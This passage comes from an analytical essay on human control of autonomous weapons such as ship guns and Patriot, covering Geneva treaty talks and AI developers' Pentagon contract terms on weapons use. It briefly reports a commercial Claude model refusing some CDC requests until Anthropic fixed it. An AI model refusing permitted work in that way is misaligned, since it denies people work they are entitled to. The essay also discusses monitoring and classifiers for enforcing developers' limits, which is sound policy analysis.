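Article 36's own account is a little looser, because it accepts that one attack may include several objects. Suppose an operator sees ten missiles on the radar and switches the gun to automatic. Firing at the salvo arguably counts as one attack, which the operator knowingly started. If the crew instead leaves the gun in automatic mode overnight, and it fires at one object at midnight and another at 4 a.m., these look like two attacks that nobody considered. Article 36 reported the usual defence of such guns, that operators understand the sensor and limit where and how long it runs, but warned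 of a "slippery slope" towards less human control unless governments said how tight those limits had to be.

A second account treats the limits themselves as the control. In June 2013 a British minister told Parliament that a few defensive systems could run automatically but that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters", according to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). Phalanx passes this test easily. How much control the crew really has depends on the limits, and duration shows this most clearly. If harmless objects that meet the gun's criteria turn up at a rate r per hour, and the gun stays in automatic mode for t hours, then

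expected mistaken engagements = r × t.

Suppose one such object appears every 1,000 hours. A crew that uses automatic mode for a 20-minute raid can expect about 0.0003 mistaken engagements. If it leaves the mode on for a 90-day deployment, it can expect about two, though a person set the parameters in both cases.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a third account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, is that its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

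A crew's reason for having the gun is to destroy threats to the ship and spare everything else. The gun's three tests of an object's movement serve that purpose only where they reliably indicate a threat. They mostly do in the open ocean in wartime, but they are less reliable beside a busy air route. Patriot failed the tracking condition with the Tornado because its criteria covered missiles that Iraq was not known to have. The tracing condition fails when nobody in the chain understands what the weapon is about to do, as in Hawley's account of the order that led to White's death.

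This account explains well why the same gun can be under control in one place and not in another. But it gives a navy no standard for how closely the gun's behaviour has to match the crew's reasons. Better software could also satisfy the tracking condition even as people do less and less.

### The dilemma

The next table applies the three accounts to the gun and to three other cases.

| | Decision on each target | Limits set beforehand | Tracking and tracing |
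|---|---|---|---|
| Ship gun, automatic for a 20-minute raid at sea | Fails | Passes | Passes if the commander understands the gun's criteria |
| Same gun, automatic for 90 days near an air route | Fails | Passes if any limits will do | Probably fails, since airliners may meet the criteria |
| Uncrewed aircraft hunting bombers in a war zone | Fails | Passes | Depends on how well it recognises bombers |
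| Drone hunting armed people in a town for an hour | Fails | Passes if any limits will do | Probably fails, since it may not recognise surrender |

If control requires a person to decide on each target, it rules out accepted defensive weapons as well as the drone that hunts people. A government that applied this requirement would have to give up Phalanx's automatic mode and tank protection systems such as Trophy, which would put its crews in more danger. If limits set beforehand are enough, the requirement rules out almost nothing, because nobody envisages a fully autonomous weapon that operates without a person setting some parameters. Article 36 had made this point two months before the minister spoke.

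One reply is that different weapons need different amounts of control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that milder forms may be enough for certain defensive systems, and for other weapons in very limited environments. They are much more critical of the Dutch approach, which relies on decisions made before deployment, and call it deeply problematic when civilians are present. Their *Toward a Normative Model* makes strict control the default and allows less only for exceptions that states list in an international agreement. Such a list could allow Phalanx without allowing every weapon that has settings, but every government would want its own weapons on it.

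The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reached a similar conclusion. In a 2020 document quoted by Drone Wars UK, it wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because they operate within tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions and not people, and a person can override them. The first two reasons apply however little time there is to respond, but the third is the weakest because a supervisor can check little in a few seconds.

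An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, rejects the standard for some weapons. It argues that having a person in the loop sometimes makes a weapon less effective, as in ship self-defence, and that illusory control distracts from other ways to make weapons safe. This is convincing for a supersonic missile seen at the horizon, but less so for Patriot in 2003, when several crews were right to hold fire.

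### Bode and Watts on air defence

In a study for Drone Wars UK, the academics Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts take the opposite view from the campaign, concluding that air defence systems already fail the standard in some situations. They think diplomats have concentrated on future weapons and overlooked the precedents set by those in service.

Their catalogue of 28 systems contains 11 close-in weapons, 11 that defend a wider area and six that intercept ballistic missiles. They chose systems to cover these three types, the leading developers and the period since the 1970s. They deliberately included Phalanx and Iron Dome, which others had called unproblematic, and three systems that had shot down airliners. For each system, they described the automated functions and how upgrades had changed them. They also looked for two proxies for human control, the time from detection to firing in automatic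 mode and the number of targets the system can handle at once.

The information came from manufacturers, defence ministries, think tanks, the press and existing databases. Bode and Watts acknowledge that many capabilities are secret and that sellers and governments use the word "autonomous" differently. They also note that crews' rules of engagement are mostly unknown, so a system may have an automatic mode that its crews seldom use.

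Five of the close-in systems, including Goalkeeper and Rapier, reportedly respond in about six seconds. Russia's S-400, a longer-range system, takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts found that designers had generally handed tasks to machines in small steps, through successive upgrades.

They then examined in detail the two Patriot fratricides and the shootdowns of three airliners: Iran Air Flight 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020. They found that operators had become supervisors with less to do, but that the remaining task was nearly impossible. Operators had to question a machine's output at speed, often without knowing how the machine had produced it. They call such control "meaningless" both because the operator can't deliberate and because human control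 has come to mean less over time.

These findings have limits. Response time measures how fast a machine can fire, not how long a crew has to decide. It matters mainly in automatic mode, where the crew must veto before the gun fires. Bode and Watts also chose the five shootdowns because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often supervision fails. In the Flight 655 case, supervision worked on another ship. The frigate USS Sides had the same radar data as the Vincennes through a data link, but its captain held fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Also, not all upgrades weaken control. An infrared camera added to the French Crotale system lets operators see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, according to its manufacturer.

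### Have these weapons lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts's larger argument is about norms, by which they mean shared understandings of what is appropriate. As states added automation, operators' part in each decision shrank. Governments rarely discussed in public whether this was acceptable, and mostly examined it only after an accident. Meanwhile dozens of states bought and operated the weapons, so a small human role came to seem normal. Bode and Watts fear that when diplomats write meaningful human control into law, existing practice will define the term.

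Some official language, such as Lord Astor's ambiguous assurance about Phalanx, supports them. Since 1987 US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal force, but Bode and Watts report that nobody has defined the phrase. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a strict treaty but was willing to accept Phalanx.

But it is hard to test for a norm that the study describes as "implicitly understood rather than explicitly stated by policymakers". Practice has also moved towards more human control at times, as when the US Army restricted Patriot's automatic mode against aircraft after 2003. Governments may also accept very little human control over shots at missiles but not over shots at people. The study makes a good case that the standard has fallen within air defence. The worry that the lower standard will spread to other weapons is reasonable,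 but so far it is a prediction.

Bode and Watts want the law to set three conditions for human control of a specific attack. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the system's choice instead of just trusting it. Bode and Watts consider this relationship between operator and machine more important than limits on the weapon's design or on where and when people use it.

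The evidence on human supervision supports their diagnosis more than it supports this ranking. If nobody can scrutinise a target in six seconds, a rule requiring crews to do so will either take the weapon out of service or encourage them to treat the check as a formality. Limits on where and for how long the weapon may operate do not depend on anyone's reaction time.

### Does long use show that autonomy is lawful?

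Defenders of autonomous weapons, including American diplomats, interpret the same decades of practice differently. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. It does not explicitly require a person to decide at the moment of firing, as Article 36 conceded when it called for a new treaty. The British government concluded in 2013 that existing law was sufficient.

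The Patriot fratricides do little to refute this, because killing allied forces by mistake is not generally a violation of the law of war. Flight 655 is a more serious case because the victims were civilians, but the people involved misread correct computer data.

Still, the record supports a narrower conclusion than its defenders sometimes draw. It comes mostly from weapons that are used close to their operators, often far from towns, against targets that few civilian objects resemble. Article 36 stresses that weighing civilian harm against military advantage is a moral judgement, with no formula for when the harm becomes too great. Firing a gun at a missile over open water rarely requires that judgement, whereas using a weapon that searches a town for vehicles would require it constantly. The long use of ship guns is therefore good evidence that autonomy can be lawful within such limits,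 but it provides very little evidence about weapons without them.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, proposed new law based on limits of this kind. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, it sent its recommendations to all states on 12 May 2021. It recommended two prohibitions and strict regulation of all other autonomous weapons.

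The first prohibition covers unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second covers autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. For the rest, the ICRC (2022) recommended a combination of limits:

- on the type of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
- on how long, over what area and on what scale the weapon operates
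- on the situation, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- on the human role, so that people can supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and switch it off.

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon is broad enough to include a ship gun. In a later position paper, the ICRC (2026) explains that a general target profile triggers the strike, so the user can't know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. That is true of Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun would probably still be allowed under both prohibitions, because its three tests are simple to explain and it is meant for missiles and aircraft. An anti-ship missile is military by nature, and the gun covers only a small zone around the ship. The crew would have to limit how long the automatic mode stays on.

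Other defensive weapons fit these rules less well. Iron Dome protects towns, so a strict rule against use near civilians would prohibit it where it is most useful. It would be hard for Trophy to meet the requirement that people can intervene in time. The ban on targeting people, like the "materiel" condition in the US exemption, would not clearly have protected the Tornado. That protection would have had to come from the limits on situation and duration.

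Scharre told Defense One (2021) that the ICRC had taken a nuanced approach, drawing on both campaigners and the US government. He expected the argument to move to the meaning of words such as "unpredictable". The ICRC's proposal largely avoids the dilemma. It does not require a decision on each shot, but it specifies which settings count, so a commander cannot satisfy it with just any parameters. However, it is vague about numbers, and the ICRC did not say how many hours in automatic mode are too many.

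### The draft text in Geneva

Governments have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), in 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its Dutch chair revised a draft, known as the rolling text, from one session to the next.

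In a speech published as Permanent Representation of the Netherlands in Geneva's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the chair listed whether to include existing defensive systems among the "controversial points" about the definition. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. That phrase does not distinguish between attack and defence, so an automatic ship gun appears to fit. *CCW Report*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, notes that the chair had put "identify" back into the definition. A government might use that word to argue that Phalanx falls outside the definition, because the gun checks only how an object moves, not what it is.

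A later clarification makes it harder to argue that the gun's settings exclude it from the definition. According to a UN transcript, the chair explained that a system still falls under the definition if people give it a class of targets and it picks the objects within that class. The only exception is a particular group that personnel have identified, such as a specific formation. The US directive makes nearly the same distinction between a target group and a type of target. "Anything fast that is heading for the ship" is a class, so the definition would cover the gun in automatic mode.

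The gun would not be illegal just because it met the definition. The draft proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that allows less human involvement at sea than in a city, so the gun's legality would depend largely on how governments interpret it.

The United States, Britain and China start from different positions on defensive ship guns. The United States calls these guns autonomous but exempts supervised defence from its senior review, and it opposes a binding treaty. Britain long avoided the question by defining autonomous weapons as machines capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction", which no ship gun comes close to doing. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, contrasts this definition with the ICRC's broader one, which covers some existing systems. A House of Lords committee recommended that Britain align its definition with other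 countries'. China's 2018 paper to the talks described weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, which would also exclude a gun with a working off switch.

Israel, whose forces rely on Iron Dome, has concentrated on the draft's scope. In another UN transcript, its delegate welcomes the words "with lethal force" and says that new wording addressed several concerns about a potentially broad definition. States could read "lethal force" to exclude a weapon that fires only at missiles, but the gun's 20-millimetre rounds would also kill the crew of an aircraft misidentified as a missile.

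### What governments agreed in November 2026

Support for negotiations grew during the talks. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis to start them, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but thought it gave negotiators enough to begin.

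The decision then passed to the treaty's review conference in November. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states there to act at once. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

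Observers were less positive about the result. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that the 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. The accounts are compatible, since a mandate to write rules does not commit any state to a treaty.

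The experts have until late 2028 to finish their work. Until they do, there is no international agreement on whether a ship gun in automatic mode is outside the rules, exempt from them, or permitted within limits.

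## What AI developers' weapons limits say

Until those rules exist, limits on using general-purpose AI models in weapons come mainly from the developers' agreements with the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms prohibit a specific use. OpenAI's limit applies only where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. xAI and Google accepted all lawful uses, though Google's contract includes a sentence about what its model "should not" do. No published clause mentions ship guns, missile interceptors or any other defensive weapon.

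### Earlier bans and the first defensive work

Developers used to refuse much more. Until 2024, OpenAI's terms of service banned all "military and warfare" use, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. That ban clearly covered a ship gun. Google had promised not to work on technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury, but dropped that pledge in 2025. Because the pledge depended on what a technology was for, Google could have argued that it didn't cover a gun built to destroy missiles.

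OpenAI took on defensive weapons work soon after it lifted its ban. On 4 December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, the maker of the Altius drone, to improve the systems that protect American and allied personnel from drones. Anduril (2024) said that OpenAI's models, trained on Anduril's data about drone threats, would quickly combine urgent information and reduce the burden on operators. A spokesperson told Defense One that operators would get the information they needed to make better decisions. These statements describe models that help classify a target while a person still decides. But the announcement also included a pledge to improve how counter-drone systems "detect, assess and respond" in real time, listed crewed aircraft among the threats, and did not specify who would authorise a shot.

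It is unclear whether the partnership has led to a fielded system. By February 2026 OpenAI had joined two defence companies in a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Unnamed sources said its technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or choose its targets. Anduril's spokesperson and these sources thus described a limited role for OpenAI's models in both projects. Limiting a model's role is different from refusing to work on certain weapons, and it can permit work on an attacking swarm as easily as on a base's defences.

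### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" standard

In a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave its acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told its chief AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the memorandum.

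The memorandum also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the board might be able to waive some or all of it. This is uncertain because the memorandum does not mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure.

The Pentagon defends the standard by arguing that the law already governs its operations and that a supplier should not overrule a lawful decision. This has some force, since a navy can't easily plan around several companies' policies, each of which might change. However, the standard is only as strict as the law, and no US law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues add in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that someone has to interpret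 the law when a new technology raises new questions, and that under this standard the customer interprets it.

### What each developer agreed to

Anthropic's limit predated the memorandum. Claude's usage policy for the military had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the policy was otherwise fairly permissive, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The order does not define "lethal autonomous warfare". In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used a different term, "fully autonomous weapons", for weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. A ship gun with a crew watching it would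 nominally fall outside that definition. The Pentagon wanted the restriction removed, and Anthropic refused.

xAI, the developer of Grok, accepted the Pentagon's standard that month for work on classified systems, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports. Nobody has published a separate weapons limit from that contract.

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified systems on 27 February and published the weapons clause the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The clause permits "all lawful purposes". It bars using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also cites the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 on the need to test autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment.

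The same page lists OpenAI's red lines, and the one on weapons is much broader: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." It has no exception for cases where policy allows autonomy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). This third version is the loosest, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody supervises.

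Google confirmed its classified deal on 28 April, a day after more than 580 employees had urged the company to refuse one. The Next Web quotes the contract as permitting "any lawful government purpose" and stating that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons "(including target selection) without appropriate human oversight and control". Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in a post quoted by Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Turner's criticism seems a fair reading of the wording, because "should not" is weaker than OpenAI's "will not" and follows a broad permission.

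These terms may be out of date. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Pentagon disclosed only that the agreements allow "lawful operational use". In July, Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February and whether all eight companies had identical terms.

### When Pentagon policy changes

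OpenAI says on its page that its limit will not loosen if the government rewrites the rules, and that any use must still "remain aligned with the current standards." Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that OpenAI's published clause probably does not fix the law at the signing date. American courts normally read such phrases as referring to the law in force when the parties carry out the contract. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to comply with applicable statutes and regulations, and the Supreme Court held that this included later ones. Parties who want to fix the law at the signing date usually write an explicit "freezing clause", which OpenAI's published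 text does not contain.

Some of the other cases that Howard and Versweyveld cite are less relevant because they show that a private contract can't stop a legislature from prohibiting something later. OpenAI's problem is that the Pentagon might later permit more. Those cases do not seem to prevent the Pentagon from promising a supplier that it will keep to an older, stricter rule.

But the clause makes no such promise about human control, because its sentence on that subject refers to "Department policy" without a date. The directive's 2023 date appears only in the sentence about testing. Howard and Versweyveld quote Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who notes that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants. The update to Directive 3000.09 that Trump ordered in June 2026 could therefore change what OpenAI has agreed to without OpenAI's consent. If a new edition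 no longer required anyone to supervise a base's counter-drone laser, the contract would probably no longer require it either.

It is also unclear what OpenAI's clause prohibits under the 2023 directive. On a strict reading, the directive's standard of appropriate human judgement does not require "human control", so the clause would prohibit almost nothing. On a more generous reading, the directive's conditions on supervision and approval count as human control, and OpenAI's contract would adopt the directive's rules, including the exemption for supervised defence. A ship gun that met the conditions could then use OpenAI's model without senior review. An attacking swarm could also use it once senior officials had approved the weapon or the Deputy Secretary had waived their review.

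### Four weapons under four sets of terms

The table applies each developer's terms to a weapon that uses that developer's model to select targets and then fires unless someone stops it. The swarm searches an area for enemy vehicles, and no operator chooses among them. For OpenAI, the table uses the more generous reading of the company's terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
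| Ship gun | Unclear | Allowed if the crew supervises it | Allowed if oversight is "appropriate" | Allowed |
| Missile interceptor | Unclear | Allowed if supervised, unless a law requires more | Allowed if oversight is "appropriate" | Allowed |
| Laser over a base | Unclear | Allowed if supervised and meant for swarms or very fast drones; otherwise needs senior review | Allowed if oversight is "appropriate" | Allowed |
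| Attacking swarm | Prohibited | Allowed after senior review or a waiver | Discouraged unless oversight is "appropriate" | Allowed if the attack is lawful |

Anthropic's prohibition covers the swarm, which is autonomous and kills the people in the vehicles it hits. Whether it covers the defensive weapons is unclear, because "lethal" is as ambiguous here as "lethal force" is in the Geneva draft. A gun that fires at missiles is prohibited only if "lethal" describes what a weapon can do to people, rather than what it is meant to do. The choice of meaning matters because a weapon meant to stop missiles can also hit an aircraft with people aboard, as the Patriot battery did when it shot down the Tornado.

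The word "warfare" may not cover every use of the laser. A laser that protects an air base in Iraq from attack drones is clearly part of a war. But at Fort Bliss, border officers were trying to shoot down what they took for drug cartels' drones, and most people would call that policing. A developer that wanted to prevent its model from being used for automatic fire over Texas could not rely on this term.

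Interceptors are the one defensive case in which a statute might settle how OpenAI's clause applies. A 1987 law requires an "affirmative human decision" for the interceptors it covers, and the contract bars the model from independently directing them. Even for these, the decision is undefined, and the Pentagon could argue that a commander makes it by switching the battery to automatic.

Google's clause is more specific than the others about target selection. If a Gemini model chose which drone to hit and separate software fired the laser, Google could say that its limit applied, whereas OpenAI might have to argue about whether choosing a target counts as "directing" a weapon. But Google's limit depends on whether oversight is "appropriate", and the published sentence doesn't define that for a crew with ten seconds to act. The Pentagon's directive uses the same word, so the Pentagon would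 probably interpret it the same way in both texts.

xAI's terms refer only to lawfulness, which may make them looser than OpenAI's even where both allow a weapon. If a service fielded a swarm without the senior review that the directive requires, it would break Pentagon policy but not necessarily the law. OpenAI could then complain that the Pentagon had broken the contract, and xAI probably could not.

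All four sets of terms leave gaps when the model does something other than pick the target. For example, engineers might use Claude to write the software that classifies threats for a ship gun, months before the gun fires. Axios described Anthropic's limit as covering the "development" of fully autonomous weapons, but the contract term "lethal autonomous warfare" suggests their use in combat. The verb "direct" in OpenAI's terms does not naturally cover writing code either.

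A model can also advise a person who formally makes the decision. Dorsey and colleagues note that Anthropic's line might allow AI targeting systems that are not fully autonomous but still make human judgement difficult. If a model labels a radar track as a missile and an operator has ten seconds to approve the shot, none of the four developers' terms clearly prohibits this, because a person authorises it. The situation closely resembles the Tornado shootdown, in which the crew approved the launch relying on the computer's label.

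### Who could detect a violation

Anthropic could not enforce its limit by technical means. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" in its order of 27 August 2026, which overturned the Pentagon's sanctions against the company. Once Anthropic has handed the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't alter the model, shut it down or read the prompts. A monitor in the government version of Claude records risk scores for prompts, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. According to The Intercept, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in a particular airstrike on Iran.

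This lack of access helped Anthropic in court, where the government had claimed that the company might sabotage its model during a war. It also means that the company could learn of a forbidden use only from the Pentagon, a contractor or the press.

Anthropic still has some influence over the model's behaviour through training before delivery. It trains Claude to follow human values, and the trained behaviour stays in the model after delivery. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. A deployed Claude model also does not receive updates, so the customer has to replace it with a new version, which Anthropic can withhold. Withholding new versions gives a developer leverage because Hegseth's memorandum calls for the latest models within 30 days of their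 public release, but it takes months to have an effect and can't stop a particular attack.

OpenAI says it runs its models in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over their safeguards, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military. It says its classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs for forbidden uses, let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

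Cloud access should let OpenAI see more than Anthropic can, but a classifier may not be able to detect whether a defensive weapon is in semi-automatic or automatic mode, which is the fact that matters most. The crew chooses the mode at the console, and a request to identify a radar track could look exactly the same in both. OpenAI's staff could learn which mode a unit was using by asking, if they worked with that unit and the military answered.

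OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only contract does not provide. This is fairly convincing for drones that may lose their radio links, but less so for a laser on a base with a cable connection or a command centre that assigns targets to several missile batteries. The argument also covers only that contract, and OpenAI has not published the terms of its partnership with Anduril.

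Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted in the court order. He runs a rival company and wrote the memo as OpenAI announced its deal, so his opinion is not independent evidence. Most of the documents that would settle the question are secret. The Pentagon released an amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February, but blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but that proves little because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

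The Pentagon also wanted a model that would rarely refuse. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for versions of OpenAI's models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted that. The Pentagon now supports OpenAI's account, but neither party has released the contract's full final text.

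Google reportedly gave up more control by agreeing to adjust its safety settings when the government asks (The Information, cited by Axios). xAI has not publicly claimed any technical means of enforcing a weapons limit, and its contract, which allows all lawful uses, leaves it few limits to enforce.

Blocking requests would be the most direct way to enforce a limit, but it poorly suits a weapon that has seconds to respond. If a classifier wrongly flagged a ship's request during a missile attack, the crew might lose the time needed to switch to another system. A developer supplying a model for such a weapon would do better to check the targets, modes and area of use before the ship sails, and inspect the records afterwards. None of the published terms clearly gives a developer the right to do either.

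## The dispute over a missile defence exception

Missile defence does not appear in any of the published terms, but Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about it for three months. Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose post makes him one of the officials who must approve a non-exempt autonomous weapon before its development. Michael says Anthropic told the Pentagon to call for permission during an attack. Anthropic denies this and says it had offered all along to allow missile defence.

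### Three months of emails

In September 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its two lawsuits over the dispute, the Pentagon then insisted for the first time that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

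Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes this exchange in its August order without quoting the clauses. An Anthropic spokesperson said that every version the company proposed "would enable our models to support missile defense and similar uses", according to Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" without exceptions, and Amodei told Michael that its draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

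"Support" could mean that Claude sorts radar tracks for a crew or that it fires the interceptors, and "similar uses" is even vaguer. Albergotti reports that Amodei told the Pentagon in February it could use Claude to automate missile defence, which suggests the broader meaning of "support".

The emails became public on 30 June 2026, and The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes several. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he was hoping for Anthropic's "revised POV", and Amodei repeated the two limits. On 15 January, according to the court, Amodei explained the proposed guardrails in detail and wrote that they came from knowing how the models behave, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles".

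Michael also rejected the idea behind a missile defence exception, writing that there was "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". The Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 does make that distinction in part, exempting some weapons from senior review because they are defensive. But Michael was objecting to a supplier deciding which weapons count as defensive, and a contract would have to define them in words that both sides could apply.

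By 15 February, Amodei thought the lawyers' drafts were obscuring the issue. He emailed Michael that evening, "I think some of our intent may have gotten lost" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026).

### What Anthropic said about a missile attack

Michael described the phone call in a sworn declaration on 24 March, after Anthropic had sued. He stated that Anthropic's leaders said at a contract meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the red lines. His sentence, as the court quotes it, does not name Amodei or mention a missile.

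People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that in early December Michael asked Amodei about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. They said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view told Albergotti that the company had instead offered an exception for missile defence.

*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post story from late February that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites a defence official who places the meeting "last month", which would be January. In this version the weapon is an intercontinental ballistic missile, and the official characterised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out". Anthropic's spokespeople called the account "patently false" in both reports.

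Michael gave another version on a podcast in early March, which SecurityWeek reported in *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said Anthropic answered the hypersonic missile scenario with "OK, we'll give you an exception for that", and he did not mention a call.

| Account | Date of the exchange | The attack | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael's declaration | 4 December | Not named in the quoted sentence | Call in real time for an exception |
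| Administration side, in Albergotti | Early December | Hypersonic missiles | Check with Anthropic during the attack |
| Defence official, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | January | A nuclear missile | Call, and "we'd work it out" |
| Michael's podcast, in SecurityWeek | During three months of talks | A Chinese hypersonic missile | An exception |
| Anthropic | Denies the phone call story | Missile defence in general | Allowed in every draft |

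December is the more likely date, because Michael gave it under oath and Albergotti's report is consistent with it. There may also have been two conversations. The type of missile matters because an intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, which leaves time for a phone call, even if making one might be a bad idea. A 90-second attack is too short for anyone to rely on a call.

The answers also differ in the role they give Anthropic. "You could call us" might be a loose offer to amend the contract if a new need came up, whereas "would have to call" in real time makes Anthropic part of the decision to fire. Someone who heard the first could honestly misremember it as the second, especially during a tense negotiation, but this is only one possible explanation.

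The court record does not settle what Anthropic's leaders said in December. The California court ruled without a trial, on facts that the two sides did not dispute, so it could not choose between two recollections of a meeting. But it found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Anthropic likewise says in its brief that it never asked for an approval role. The court understood Michael's account as describing an offer to permit an exception, which is much milder than the Pentagon's description.

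The Pentagon had used the harsher description to justify its sanctions. In a memorandum dated 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and gave this as one reason the company had become an unacceptable risk.

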